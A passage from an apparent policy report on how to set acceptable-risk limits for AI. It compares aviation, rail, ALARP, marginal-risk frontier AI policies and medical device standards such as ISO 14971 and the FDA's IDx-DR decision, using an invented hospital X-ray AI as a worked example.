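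Defenders of parity can reply that a stricter limit leaves patients with the bad service they already have. This is true when the only choice is between the AI and the present service, and then even a poor system may be worth using temporarily if it does less harm. But that doesn't justify settling for such a system when the hospital could cheaply do better.

The parity rule is incomplete as an acceptance criterion, and measuring human error better would not fix that. The human error rate measures how much harm patients suffer now, not how much of it the hospital could reasonably prevent. Suppose a later version of the X-ray AI still missed something on 200 films a year, but with the same mix of severity as the radiologists' 300 misses. It would pass comfortably. Even if a radiologist could catch 60 of the 200 by spending a few days rechecking the 1,000 least certain films, the parity rule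 would give the hospital no reason to ask for it.

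## Choosing a limit: the rules used in other industries

The aviation, rail and nuclear industries had to decide how much risk to accept long before hospitals faced the same question about AI. Some of their rules set a fixed numerical limit, and others compare a new system with whatever it replaces. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires an organisation to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they save. The same system can pass one rule and fail another, so an organisation that picks its rule after seeing the test results may well find one that its system passes.

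### Aviation's one in a billion

A catastrophic failure, in aviation, is one that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. The limit for each such failure is one per billion flight hours. It looks like a principle, but it came from an accident rate and two rough assumptions. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces it to British regulators who were certifying Concorde:

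1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Faults in aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. In a new design, all such faults together should therefore cause no more than 10⁻⁷ severe accidents per hour.
3. An aircraft has at most 100 different system failures that could be catastrophic.
4. If each gets an equal share, the limit for one of them is 10⁻⁷/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

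The last two steps were needed because, as the older European guidance *AMJ 25.1309* explains, nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the overall target until engineers had analysed all its systems. With a separate limit for each failure, engineers can check the rudder controls without waiting for the analysis of the brakes.

The number is less absolute than it looks, because the first two steps compare new aircraft with old ones and the figure of 100 is an assumption. If an aircraft had 500 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, their combined rate would be five times the overall target. A limit per hour also allows more accidents each year as traffic grows. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year, with 100 failures all at the limit, would have five such accidents a year. The FAA states that its values are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since Concorde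 because aircraft designed with them, and with other precautions, have proved acceptably safe in service.

One of those precautions is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if its probability is within the one-in-a-billion limit. Meeting the limit isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA also limits hidden faults. If a backup has failed unnoticed, the combined probability of the further failures that would then be catastrophic must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The probability of the hidden fault itself must not exceed 1 in 1,000.

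An absolute target suits an AI system that could kill many people at once, especially where no human performs a comparable task. But aviation engineers reach such tiny probabilities by combining parts whose failure rates they know. Two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion. Two copies of one AI model aren't independent, and nobody has a table of failure rates for the kinds of X-ray that might confuse it. (Whether anyone could confirm so low a rate by testing is a separate problem.)

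Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is easier to apply to AI. If the invented hospital group's AI wrongly reports a film as normal, no radiologist will catch the mistake. An aviation engineer would reject that arrangement for a catastrophic function, however low the failure rate. The hospital doesn't have to be as strict, because one missed tumour harms one patient rather than 200 passengers, but a fault that affected hundreds of films would be closer to the aviation case.

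### Minimum endogenous mortality

Railway engineers sometimes start from the ordinary risk of dying. Minimum endogenous mortality takes as its benchmark the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15. The 1999 edition of the European railway standard EN 50126 puts this at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. A new technical system should not add noticeably to it. The usual calculation assumes that a person encounters about 20 such systems and allows each a twentieth of the benchmark:

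0.0002/20 = 0.00001, or one death per 100,000 people a year.

This rule gives absurd results for the X-ray AI. The radiologists make one critical miss per 1,000 films reported as normal. If one critical miss in ten is fatal and each patient has one film a year, the rule would count the radiologists as causing one death per 10,000 patients a year, ten times the limit. The AI makes two critical misses per 1,000, which would put it at twenty times the limit. A hospital that applied the rule would have to stop reading X-rays, and more patients would die.

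The rule fails here because it was meant for hazards that a new system introduces. A missed tumour was already there, and the reader failed to find it. The rule would make more sense for an AI-driven trolley that delivers linen along hospital corridors and could run somebody over. The trolley would introduce that risk, and the hospital could apply the rule without knowing how often human porters hit people.

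### At least as good as the existing system

GAMAB, a rule common in European transport, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing one. The name stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good". The limit is the existing system's accident rate, if that rate has been measured.

GAMAB resembles the parity rule, but its comparator doesn't have to be human. If a hospital already uses an AI that makes half as many critical misses as radiologists do, the next version has to at least match that AI. The parity rule would let the next version make as many critical misses as the radiologists. GAMAB therefore suits upgrades, which are frequent in AI, and any replacement of a service with good records. It can't be used for a task that nobody has done before, and if the predecessor was dangerous, it allows the replacement to be equally dangerous.

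The word "overall" means that a new train can have slightly worse doors if it has much better brakes. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar principle, under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. This flexibility could hide harm to a small group of patients, as any comparison of averages could.

Automated driving has a similar rule called positive risk balance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) defines it as a requirement that an automated vehicle carry less risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. A modern car with automatic braking is harder to beat than the average car on the road, since some cars on the road are 15 years old. Under this rule, developers must also weigh the harm a system causes against the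 harm it prevents, which suits safety devices because they do some of both.

### How ISO 21448 uses these rules

ISO 21448 is an international standard for driving systems that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken, for example when a camera mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the standard lists ALARP, minimum endogenous mortality, positive risk balance and GAMAB as possible rationales for a limit, and permits others. The manufacturer picks one, finds a matching benchmark, derives an acceptance criterion and then sets a target for its tests.

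An appendix to the standard works through an example. An automatic emergency brake prevents rear-end collisions, but it can also cause one by braking for no reason. The example requires that it brake wrongly no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Traffic statistics supply the limit:

distance between collisions = total distance driven in a year / rear-end collisions in that year

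With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, the brake may act wrongly at most once every 2 million kilometres. A safety factor of 2 would raise the distance to 4 million kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues interpret the example as positive risk balance, although the standard doesn't call it that. They point out that the limit is cautious because most needless braking causes no collision, but generous because the brake can't prevent every collision that humans cause.

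It is hard for an international standard to avoid letting manufacturers choose their own limit, but this leaves open the moral question of what risk is acceptable. The related standard ISO 26262, quoted in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025), calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts", which neither a carmaker nor a hospital can simply look up.

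### Sharing a total limit among failures

The emergency-brake calculation covers one kind of failure, and a manufacturer has to repeat it for each of the others. Anyone who starts with a limit for the whole system has to divide it among the kinds of failure. Aviation gives each kind an equal share, which is the simplest method but ignores how often each failure has a chance to occur.

Op den Camp and de Gelder estimate a vehicle's total risk by taking every traffic situation it could meet and multiplying the exposure, the probability of a crash and the severity of the result. The total risk is the sum of these products, and the same sum can be run backwards to divide up a limit. Suppose the hospital group allows 20 critical misses a year and has listed three kinds:

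| Critical miss | Films on which it could happen | Limit with equal shares | Limit shared by exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 20,000 | 6.7 a year (0.33 per 1,000) | 12.5 a year (0.63 per 1,000) |
| Serious injury | 8,000 | 6.7 a year (0.83 per 1,000) | 5 a year (0.63 per 1,000) |
| Misplaced tube | 4,000 | 6.7 a year (1.67 per 1,000) | 2.5 a year (0.63 per 1,000) |

Spreading the 20 misses over 32,000 opportunities gives a rate of 0.63 per 1,000 for each kind of failure. If each kind were instead allowed an equal share of the misses, a patient with a misplaced tube would get only a fifth of the protection of a patient with a tumour. If one kind of failure were twice as harmful as another, the hospital could halve the permitted rate for the more harmful one.

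Both columns divide the whole limit among the listed failures, leaving nothing for unlisted ones. Reserving a fifth for those would lower the limits in the last column to 10, 4 and 2. The hospital might also depart from these shares if one failure were much cheaper to prevent than the others. ALARP requires this kind of reasoning throughout.

### ALARP and its two limits

All the rules above let an organisation stop reducing risk once it reaches a set number. The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle gives Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a reason to ask for further reductions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that could have major chemical accidents, traces the approach to a 1992 document on nuclear power that divided risks into three regions. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever its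 benefits, and one below a lower limit is broadly acceptable. A risk between the two limits is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the upper limit for the annual risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The lower limit is 1 in a million for both. For the British nuclear industry, Ziosi and colleagues give limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant-year. A nuclear document now published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says other industries need not use exactly the same limits, because people tolerate some hazards more readily than others.

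The X-ray example supports that caution. If one in ten critical misses were fatal, the radiologists' patients would face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which is HSE's upper limit for the public, and the AI's patients would face a risk of 1 in 5,000. HSE's figures concern people who live near a factory, not patients who are already ill, so the hospital would need its own upper limit. The radiologists' rate of critical misses is an obvious candidate. But both risks are so far above 1 in a million that the duty to look for reasonable improvements would clearly apply.

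An organisation in the middle region may refuse an improvement only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test goes back to a 1949 English court case about a miner who died when part of a mine roadway collapsed. A summary of HSE's view, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), from an association of British pipeline operators, puts it as a formula. A measure isn't worth doing if

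costs / benefits > 1 × DF

where DF, the disproportion factor, is greater than 1 and rises with the risk. If DF is 3, the organisation has to spend up to £3 to prevent £1 worth of harm. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that the organisation must first subtract any savings the measure brings it.

### ALARP for the X-ray AI

The hospital group's AI would make 40 critical misses a year on its 20,000 "normal" films (20,000 × 0.002). Suppose the group instead sends the 4,000 films about which the AI is least certain to radiologists. At five minutes each, this takes 333 hours a year. On the remaining 16,000 films, the AI's rate of critical misses falls from 2 to 0.8 per 1,000:

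- AI: 16,000 × 0.0008 = 12.8 critical misses
- Radiologists: 4,000 × 0.001 = 4 critical misses

| Who reads the 20,000 films | Critical misses a year | Radiologists' hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 40 | 0 |
| Radiologists alone | 20 | 1,667 |
| AI, with 4,000 films sent to radiologists | about 17 | 333 |

The change avoids about 23 critical misses and takes roughly 14 hours of a radiologist's time for each one avoided. Few hospitals could argue that 14 hours is grossly disproportionate to a missed tumour. At £100 an hour, avoiding each miss would cost about £1,400. If a critical miss loses a patient 2 QALYs, as assumed earlier, and the hospital values a QALY at £25,000, avoiding one is worth £50,000, so the measure would be required even with a disproportion factor of 1.

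ALARP can also require more than parity. Suppose that sending only 3,000 films to radiologists would bring critical misses down to 20, the all-human figure. A parity rule for critical misses would let the hospital stop there. Having radiologists read another 1,000 films would take 83 more hours and prevent about three more misses, at 26 hours each. That is twice the time spent per miss already prevented, but still a small amount of time for preventing a miss, so ALARP requires the extra reading.

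The calculation assumes that radiologists do as well on the uncertain films as on the rest. If those films are harder and radiologists make 2 critical misses per 1,000 on them, the total is 20.8 critical misses, slightly more than radiologists would make alone. The measure would still avoid a critical miss for every 17 hours, so ALARP would still require it, but the hospital would fail a strict parity rule and might therefore need both rules.

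The same method could rule out the whole plan. Suppose radiologists also checked the other 16,000 films and caught half of the AI's remaining critical misses. This would take 1,333 hours and prevent about six misses, or 208 hours per miss prevented. At £100 an hour, preventing each miss would cost roughly £21,000, less than half the benefit. ALARP would then seem to require a radiologist to read every film, as before.

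Money may be the wrong measure if the hospital can't hire more radiologists, because checking these films then takes time away from other patients' scans. If radiologists could prevent one critical miss per 100 hours by reading those other scans, the 333 hours needed to check the 4,000 uncertain films would prevent about three misses if spent on other patients and 23 if spent on the films. The 1,333 hours needed to check the remaining films would prevent 13 misses among other patients but only six among the films. Sending the uncertain films to radiologists is therefore worthwhile on either calculation, while checking the rest depends on whether radiologists are that scarce. A hospital that leaves the rest unchecked for this reason should have to show that it can't hire more radiologists.

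ALARP suits AI systems with adjustable safeguards, such as a cut-off or the share of cases that people review, because the hospital can work out the cost of each further step. To apply it, the hospital needs a list of possible measures and evidence of what each would achieve. ALARP can't require a measure that nobody has thought of, and a provider that controls the software may know of cheap improvements that the hospital doesn't.

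### Marginal risk in frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, rarely state how much harm they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies, all below 25% on defining a risk tolerance that outsiders could verify. Many of the companies instead consider marginal risk, which is how much a model changes risk compared with some baseline.

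It is reasonable to ask how much risk a model adds beyond existing alternatives. If it explains only what library books already do, withholding it prevents little harm. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) add in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that comparing risks is easier than measuring the total risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model does more than match the effectiveness of existing tools.

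How risky a model looks depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list four: how people perform, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. A model that gives criminals substantial help could look dangerous compared with a world without modern AI but harmless compared with those existing models.

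A percentage increase in risk can mislead even when the baseline is agreed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

Competitors' models are the most controversial baseline. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit references to this baseline in the policies of six companies in October 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's policy allowed it to reduce safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI had to rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

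The argument for such clauses is that a company's safeguards achieve little if criminals can use a competitor's less protected model instead. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The company would also have to know how capable the competitor's model is and how good its safeguards are, though companies struggle to measure even their own. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because more people receive harmful medical advice if two chatbots give it instead of one. Similarly, another hospital's worse AI could never justify a weaker limit for the X-ray AI, because the two systems' misses harm different patients.

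A competitor baseline can also rise. Suppose each new model is 5% riskier than the riskiest one available, and every developer regards 5% as negligible. After ten releases the risk is 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one careless company raises the baseline risk and the others follow at once. They doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

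Marginal risk and GAMAB both rely on comparison, but GAMAB compares a new system with the service it replaces, so each improvement makes the next comparison stricter. Under marginal risk, a competitor baseline makes the comparison looser whenever the competitor is worse. Comparing every release with the risk level at one fixed date would expose the accumulated rise in risk, and an absolute ceiling would stop it.

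Companies often revise these policies. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in September 2025, allows marginal increases relative to competitors to justify deployment. Anthropic has replaced the policy that Williams and colleagues quoted. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to reverse the new version's retreat from commitments to pause and to adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk.

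*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes testing models that anyone can download according to how they compare with the best closed models. Models that exceed that level would get the most intensive testing and outside audits, those at the same level would get standardised tests, and those well below it would get a lighter check. This directs effort to the models that add most to what closed models can already do. But as the best closed models improve, a level of capability that once required an outside audit would qualify for the lighter check, even if it were no less dangerous.

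### Conditions that no number covers

A system can meet any of these limits and still impose its risk unfairly. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier et al.) partly addresses this by requiring that a residual risk be limited and justified, and that its assessment be open to revision.

A risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm. Besides probability and severity, the assessment must cover how many people the system could harm, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether they can be reversed, and whether small harms could add up to a large one. A frequent failure may be tolerable if it is contained and easy to repair. An irreversible catastrophe doesn't become acceptable just because it is unlikely. For the X-ray AI, the average of 17 critical misses a year would therefore not be enough to show that the risk is limited without the limit, suggested earlier, on how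 many patients one fault could affect.

Whether a limit is justified depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. Van Lier and colleagues draw on the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. People may put up with a technology that isn't ethically acceptable because they lack information or have no alternative. If the hospital's patients don't complain, it may be because nobody told them that no radiologist reads their films.

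The assessment is modifiable if the organisation can revise it when circumstances change. The paper's example is playground equipment that was judged safe until it began burning children's skin in hotter summers. A hospital's limit could become outdated when its patients change, or when a cheap new safeguard makes 17 critical misses a year harder to justify.

These conditions don't specify a number, and two boards could reasonably disagree about whether a bound is "credible". They are more useful for checking a limit than for replacing one.

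| Rule | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute target | A tolerable accident rate, known failure rates for parts, and a count of possible failures | The count may be wrong, AI failures may not be independent, and the total harm grows with use |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | A natural death rate and an assumed number of technical systems | It rejects useful services for people who are already at risk |
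| GAMAB | Reliable records of the existing system | It accepts a bad predecessor and has no answer for a new task |
| Positive risk balance | Estimates of the harm that the system prevents and causes | Overstated benefits can hide new harms |
| ALARP | A list of possible safeguards, with the cost and effect of each | The result depends on disputed values and on safeguards that somebody has thought of |
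| Marginal risk | A stated baseline and enough information to compare with it | Baselines differ, and one based on competitors can let the total risk climb |
| Limited, justified and modifiable risk | Bounds on harm, a fair account of who bears it, and the power to revise or stop | It gives no number, so people can disagree about whether a system passes |

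## How medical device standards judge residual risk

Medical device manufacturers have to judge the residual risk of every product they sell, and they may weigh that risk against the device's benefits, which an absolute limit does not account for. Pacemakers, for example, are in use even though a faulty one can kill a patient. ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk, sets out how manufacturers should make this judgement, and regulators would expect the provider of an X-ray AI to follow it.

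The current edition of the standard dates from 2019, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed it in March 2025. According to ISO's summary (2019), manufacturers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so manufacturers choose those levels themselves. For most riskier devices, a notified body (an organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices) then reviews the manufacturer's reasoning in Europe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does so in the United States.

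### The steps of ISO 14971

A draft guide to using the standard for machine learning, ISO's *Medical devices*, restates the manufacturer's main duties in order:

1. Senior managers adopt a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk.
2. The manufacturer writes a plan containing those criteria and a method for judging the overall residual risk.
3. It describes the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then lists the hazards and the situations in which each could hurt somebody.
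4. It estimates the probability and severity of each harm and compares the risk with the criteria.
5. It reduces unacceptable risks, first through safer design, then through protective measures such as alarms or human oversight, and last through warnings and training.
6. It checks that these controls work and judges each risk that remains. If a risk still fails the criteria and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer can examine whether the benefits outweigh it.
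7. It weighs the overall residual risk against the benefits of the intended use.
8. After release, it collects data on safety and returns to the analysis if the data contradict it.

Warnings come last in step 5 because they work only if a busy person reads and remembers them. Step 7 is necessary because a device could have fifty small risks, each acceptable by itself, that together outweigh its benefits.

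For the probability in step 4, an annex to ISO 14971 separates two questions. P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm:

probability of harm = P₁ × P₂

One hazardous situation for the invented hospital group's AI is reporting a film as normal when it has a critical finding. The AI makes 2 such misses per 1,000 films it reports as normal, so P₁ is 0.002. If one in ten of these misses is fatal, P₂ is 0.1 and the probability of death is 0.0002, or 20 deaths per 100,000 films reported as normal.

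Suppose the provider's plan allows 5 deaths per 100,000 films. The AI fails, so the provider adds a control that sends the least certain fifth of the films to radiologists. On the films that the AI still reports, its rate of critical misses falls to 0.8 per 1,000, as in the earlier example, and the estimate falls to 8 deaths per 100,000. That still fails. If nothing else is practicable, the provider can turn to benefit-risk analysis and point out that the radiologists' own rate, 1 critical miss per 1,000, implies 10 deaths per 100,000. (The comparison favours the AI somewhat, because the films it keeps are the easier ones and radiologists might also do better than average on them.)

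A second provider with the same software could set its criterion at 10 deaths per 100,000. Its AI would then pass at step 6 without any benefit-risk analysis of that risk. Both providers could be following the standard. Their policies must still take account of regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of patients and others, but none of those gives a figure for missed tumours.

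The standard defines a benefit as a good effect on a person's health, on patient management or on public health. Lower staff costs therefore don't count, though quicker reports might. The hospital group wants the AI mainly because it frees radiologists' time. To count that time as a benefit in the analysis, somebody would have to show how it helps patients, such as through earlier scans for people who are already ill.

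### Europe's duty to reduce risk as far as possible

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers the X-ray AI now and will still cover it once the AI Act's high-risk rules also apply. It goes further than ISO 14971. Its Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. The remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be judged acceptable.

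Under ISO 14971 alone, a manufacturer could stop reducing a risk once it met the manufacturer's own criteria. The regulation requires manufacturers to reduce every risk further if possible, even one that already meets those criteria. It also gives them less room to consider cost than ALARP, which they may adopt as their policy under the standard. When Europe's standards body adopted the previous edition of ISO 14971 in 2012, it warned manufacturers that ALARP includes economic considerations, while the EU law of the time did not.

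The benefit-risk ratio limits the duty to reduce risk "as far as possible". Without that limit, the provider of an X-ray AI would have to make the software flag every film, which would remove the whole benefit. The rule gives less help in less extreme cases. In the Danish study, raising the AI's sensitivity from 98.0% to 99.9% avoided nearly all its misses but more than halved the number of films it could clear. The rule doesn't settle whether that change improves the ratio, so someone still has to decide how many cleared films are worth one miss.

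### Guidance for machine learning

ISO (2026) published a companion guide, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June 2026. It applies the existing process to devices that use machine learning and adds no new requirements. NSF, which advises manufacturers, considers the guide's table of hazards the most useful part in its review, *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). The table's 15 rows cover hazards such as poor data, bias and users who trust the output too much, and link each one to a possible harm and possible controls. The guide also has a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning.

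The most demanding additions apply after release. A machine-learning system can get worse when the scanners or patients change, even if its software doesn't. Under the guide, where monitoring matters for safety, the manufacturer's plan should state how it will monitor performance, what would trigger retraining and how it could return to an earlier version. The August 2025 draft also advised manufacturers to document the acceptable range of performance before release, so that they could tell when a device fell outside it. It suggested testing for bias by changing the age, sex or race in a patient's record and checking whether the diagnosis changes, though for some diagnoses a change would be correct.

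According to NSF, the guide mentions sample sizes, label reliability and the detection of declining performance but doesn't develop a method for any of them. It also gives no thresholds for them, so a provider could cite every clause and still have no defensible figure for how many misses should trigger a withdrawal.

The guide also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. The draft that went to a vote in August 2025 had no such exclusion in its scope. NSF thinks the line is hard to draw, since these models also learn from training data and so meet the guide's definition of machine learning. A language model restricted to answering "normal" or "not normal" behaves much like the classifiers the guide covers. The exclusion makes more sense for a model that writes whole reports. Much of the guidance assumes a limited set of outputs and a right answer for each, whereas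 a written report can be wrong in many ways and two good reports can differ.

A manufacturer of a device with a language model still has to manage its risks, and ISO 14971 itself has no such exclusion. For the details, it can draw on several other documents that NSF lists:

- AAMI TIR 34971, the American guidance from 2023 on which the new guide builds
- papers on machine learning from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum
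- joint principles from the American, Canadian and British regulators
- Health Canada's 2025 guidance for manufacturers seeking approval

The manufacturer can also use the new guide's hazard table to help identify hazards, as long as it doesn't claim that the guide covers its product. None of these documents sets an acceptable rate of invented findings in X-ray reports.

### IDx-DR and its goals

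Regulators sometimes have to turn the judgement into a number. The best-documented case is IDx-DR, which in April 2018 became the first AI the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of American patients had their eyes examined as often as recommended.

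*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. In 2017 the researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care practices. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the AI after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same patients, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the AI's results. This was a hard test for the AI because the readers had better images.

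Full results were available for 819 patients. The AI identified 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the other 621. To find enough patients with the disease, the researchers had recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes. The trial's planned statistical model gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and, after correcting for the extra recruitment, a specificity of 90.7%. The goals were 85% and 82.5%.

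The trial did not prove that sensitivity was above 85%, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. To succeed, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The higher figures, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, were the levels assumed in planning it. The confidence interval for specificity was entirely above 82.5%, with a lower end of 88.3%.

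The paper compares these results with ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes in three earlier studies that used the same grading scale. The table shows what each sensitivity would mean if 1,000 people came for screening and 240 had the disease, about the proportion in the trial:

| | Sensitivity | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists, three earlier studies | 33%, 34% and 73% | 161, 158 and 65 |
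| Level that the trial had to rule out | 75% | 60 |
| Goal | 85% | 36 |
| IDx-DR | 87.2% | 31 |

Even the level the trial had to rule out was therefore higher than the ophthalmologists' best result. The comparison is only suggestive, because the ophthalmologists saw different patients in different years. The FDA also did not need to rely on it, since many of the patients would not have seen an ophthalmologist at all.

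Abràmoff and colleagues report that the goals reflected the expected number of participants and "pre-specified regulatory requirements", and the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, uses nearly the same words. Neither document explains why 85% was enough but 80% was not. Because the goals depended partly on how many people the company expected to recruit, they were at least partly a practical compromise. The company paid for the trial, and its researchers designed it with advice from the FDA on what to measure and how to test it.

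The FDA based its decision on more than the two percentages. Of the 581 patients whom the AI cleared, 25 had the disease, or 43 wrong all-clears per 1,000. That is more than four times the invented X-ray AI's rate of 10, but most of the misses were less urgent. Judged by the photographs, 38 patients had sight-threatening disease, and the AI caught 37 of them. The FDA also reasoned that retinopathy usually develops slowly, so a later screening could catch cases the first one missed.

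Its summary adds that annual eye examinations would find the disease in some of the patients the device misses. This is a weak safeguard for a device meant to reach people who skip that examination. The company's application contained no specific information on patients' views of the risks.

### How the FDA sets goals now

The FDA's 2018 decision created a category for similar later devices. Manufacturers must measure sensitivity and specificity, report confidence intervals and test the device under realistic conditions, but the rules set no minimum figures. Performance goals have since varied. For AEYE-DS, a similar device that the FDA cleared in 2022, the goals were a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*.

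The sensitivity goal was probably harder to meet than IDx-DR's 85%, although the number is lower. Another summary by Innolitics lists the criteria as minimums for the lower end of the confidence interval. The equivalent figures for IDx-DR are 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity, which its trial had to rule out. On that basis, the requirements rose by 7 percentage points for sensitivity and 9.5 for specificity in four years. Two devices aren't enough to establish a trend, but they show that comparing goals can mislead if you don't know how each trial tested them.

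An updated device may not need a goal of its own. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records that the FDA cleared that version in 2022 because it was substantially equivalent to the previous one. The evidence came from running the new version on data from the original trial. This resembles GAMAB, the transport rule that a new system must be at least as good as the one it replaces. Comparing a device with its predecessor is quick and cheap, but it carries forward whatever judgement the FDA made in 2018.

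The FDA has no settled method for generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper. The accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers obtain clearance, describes the discussion paper's main ideas.

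The paper rates a device on how independently it acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision, and on how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. The FDA would want more evidence for a device that rated higher on both scales. A system that prescribed antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would rank below one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower the rating.

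Manufacturers would first test the finished device, not just the underlying model, on up to ten abilities. These include recognising emergencies, staying within its intended role, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. Manufacturers would set the methods and acceptance criteria in advance. After these tests, they would confirm the results in conditions closer to practice, for example by running the device silently alongside normal care or, for some devices, in a full clinical trial. The FDA compares this to how medicine assesses doctors, who also can't be tested on every case they will meet.

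For outputs that have no single right answer, the paper suggests possible comparators rather than a percentage. One is the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, and another is "a median clinician in practice". The median clinician is a fairly lenient version of the parity rule, because half of all clinicians do better. It is also less strict than Britain's "careful and competent" standard for self-driving cars if careless clinicians pull the median down. The panel is stricter than the median clinician because a group can correct its members' individual mistakes.

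The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has lobbied for this since 2024 and would gain business from it, argues that a trial tests one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is true where errors are discovered, but very few would be under the hospital group's plan. The first patients would bear the uncertainty, with no way of knowing that their outcomes were being used as evidence.

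Patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The agency has few precedents to guide it. Innolitics points to UpDoc, a device cleared in December 2025 that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. But MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two sources may be counting differently, because UpDoc uses a fixed protocol behind the conversation.

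### The hospital's own assessment in England

ISO 14971 is written for manufacturers and expressly excludes decisions about using a device in a particular clinical procedure. In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and its counterpart, DCB0160, applies to the organisations that deploy them, including hospitals. Both require a documented process for managing clinical risk, overseen by a clinical safety officer. A hospital therefore can't rely only on the manufacturer's assessment and has to consider its own patients, staff and IT systems.

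The guidance for the two standards includes an example of a risk matrix, which many organisations use:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

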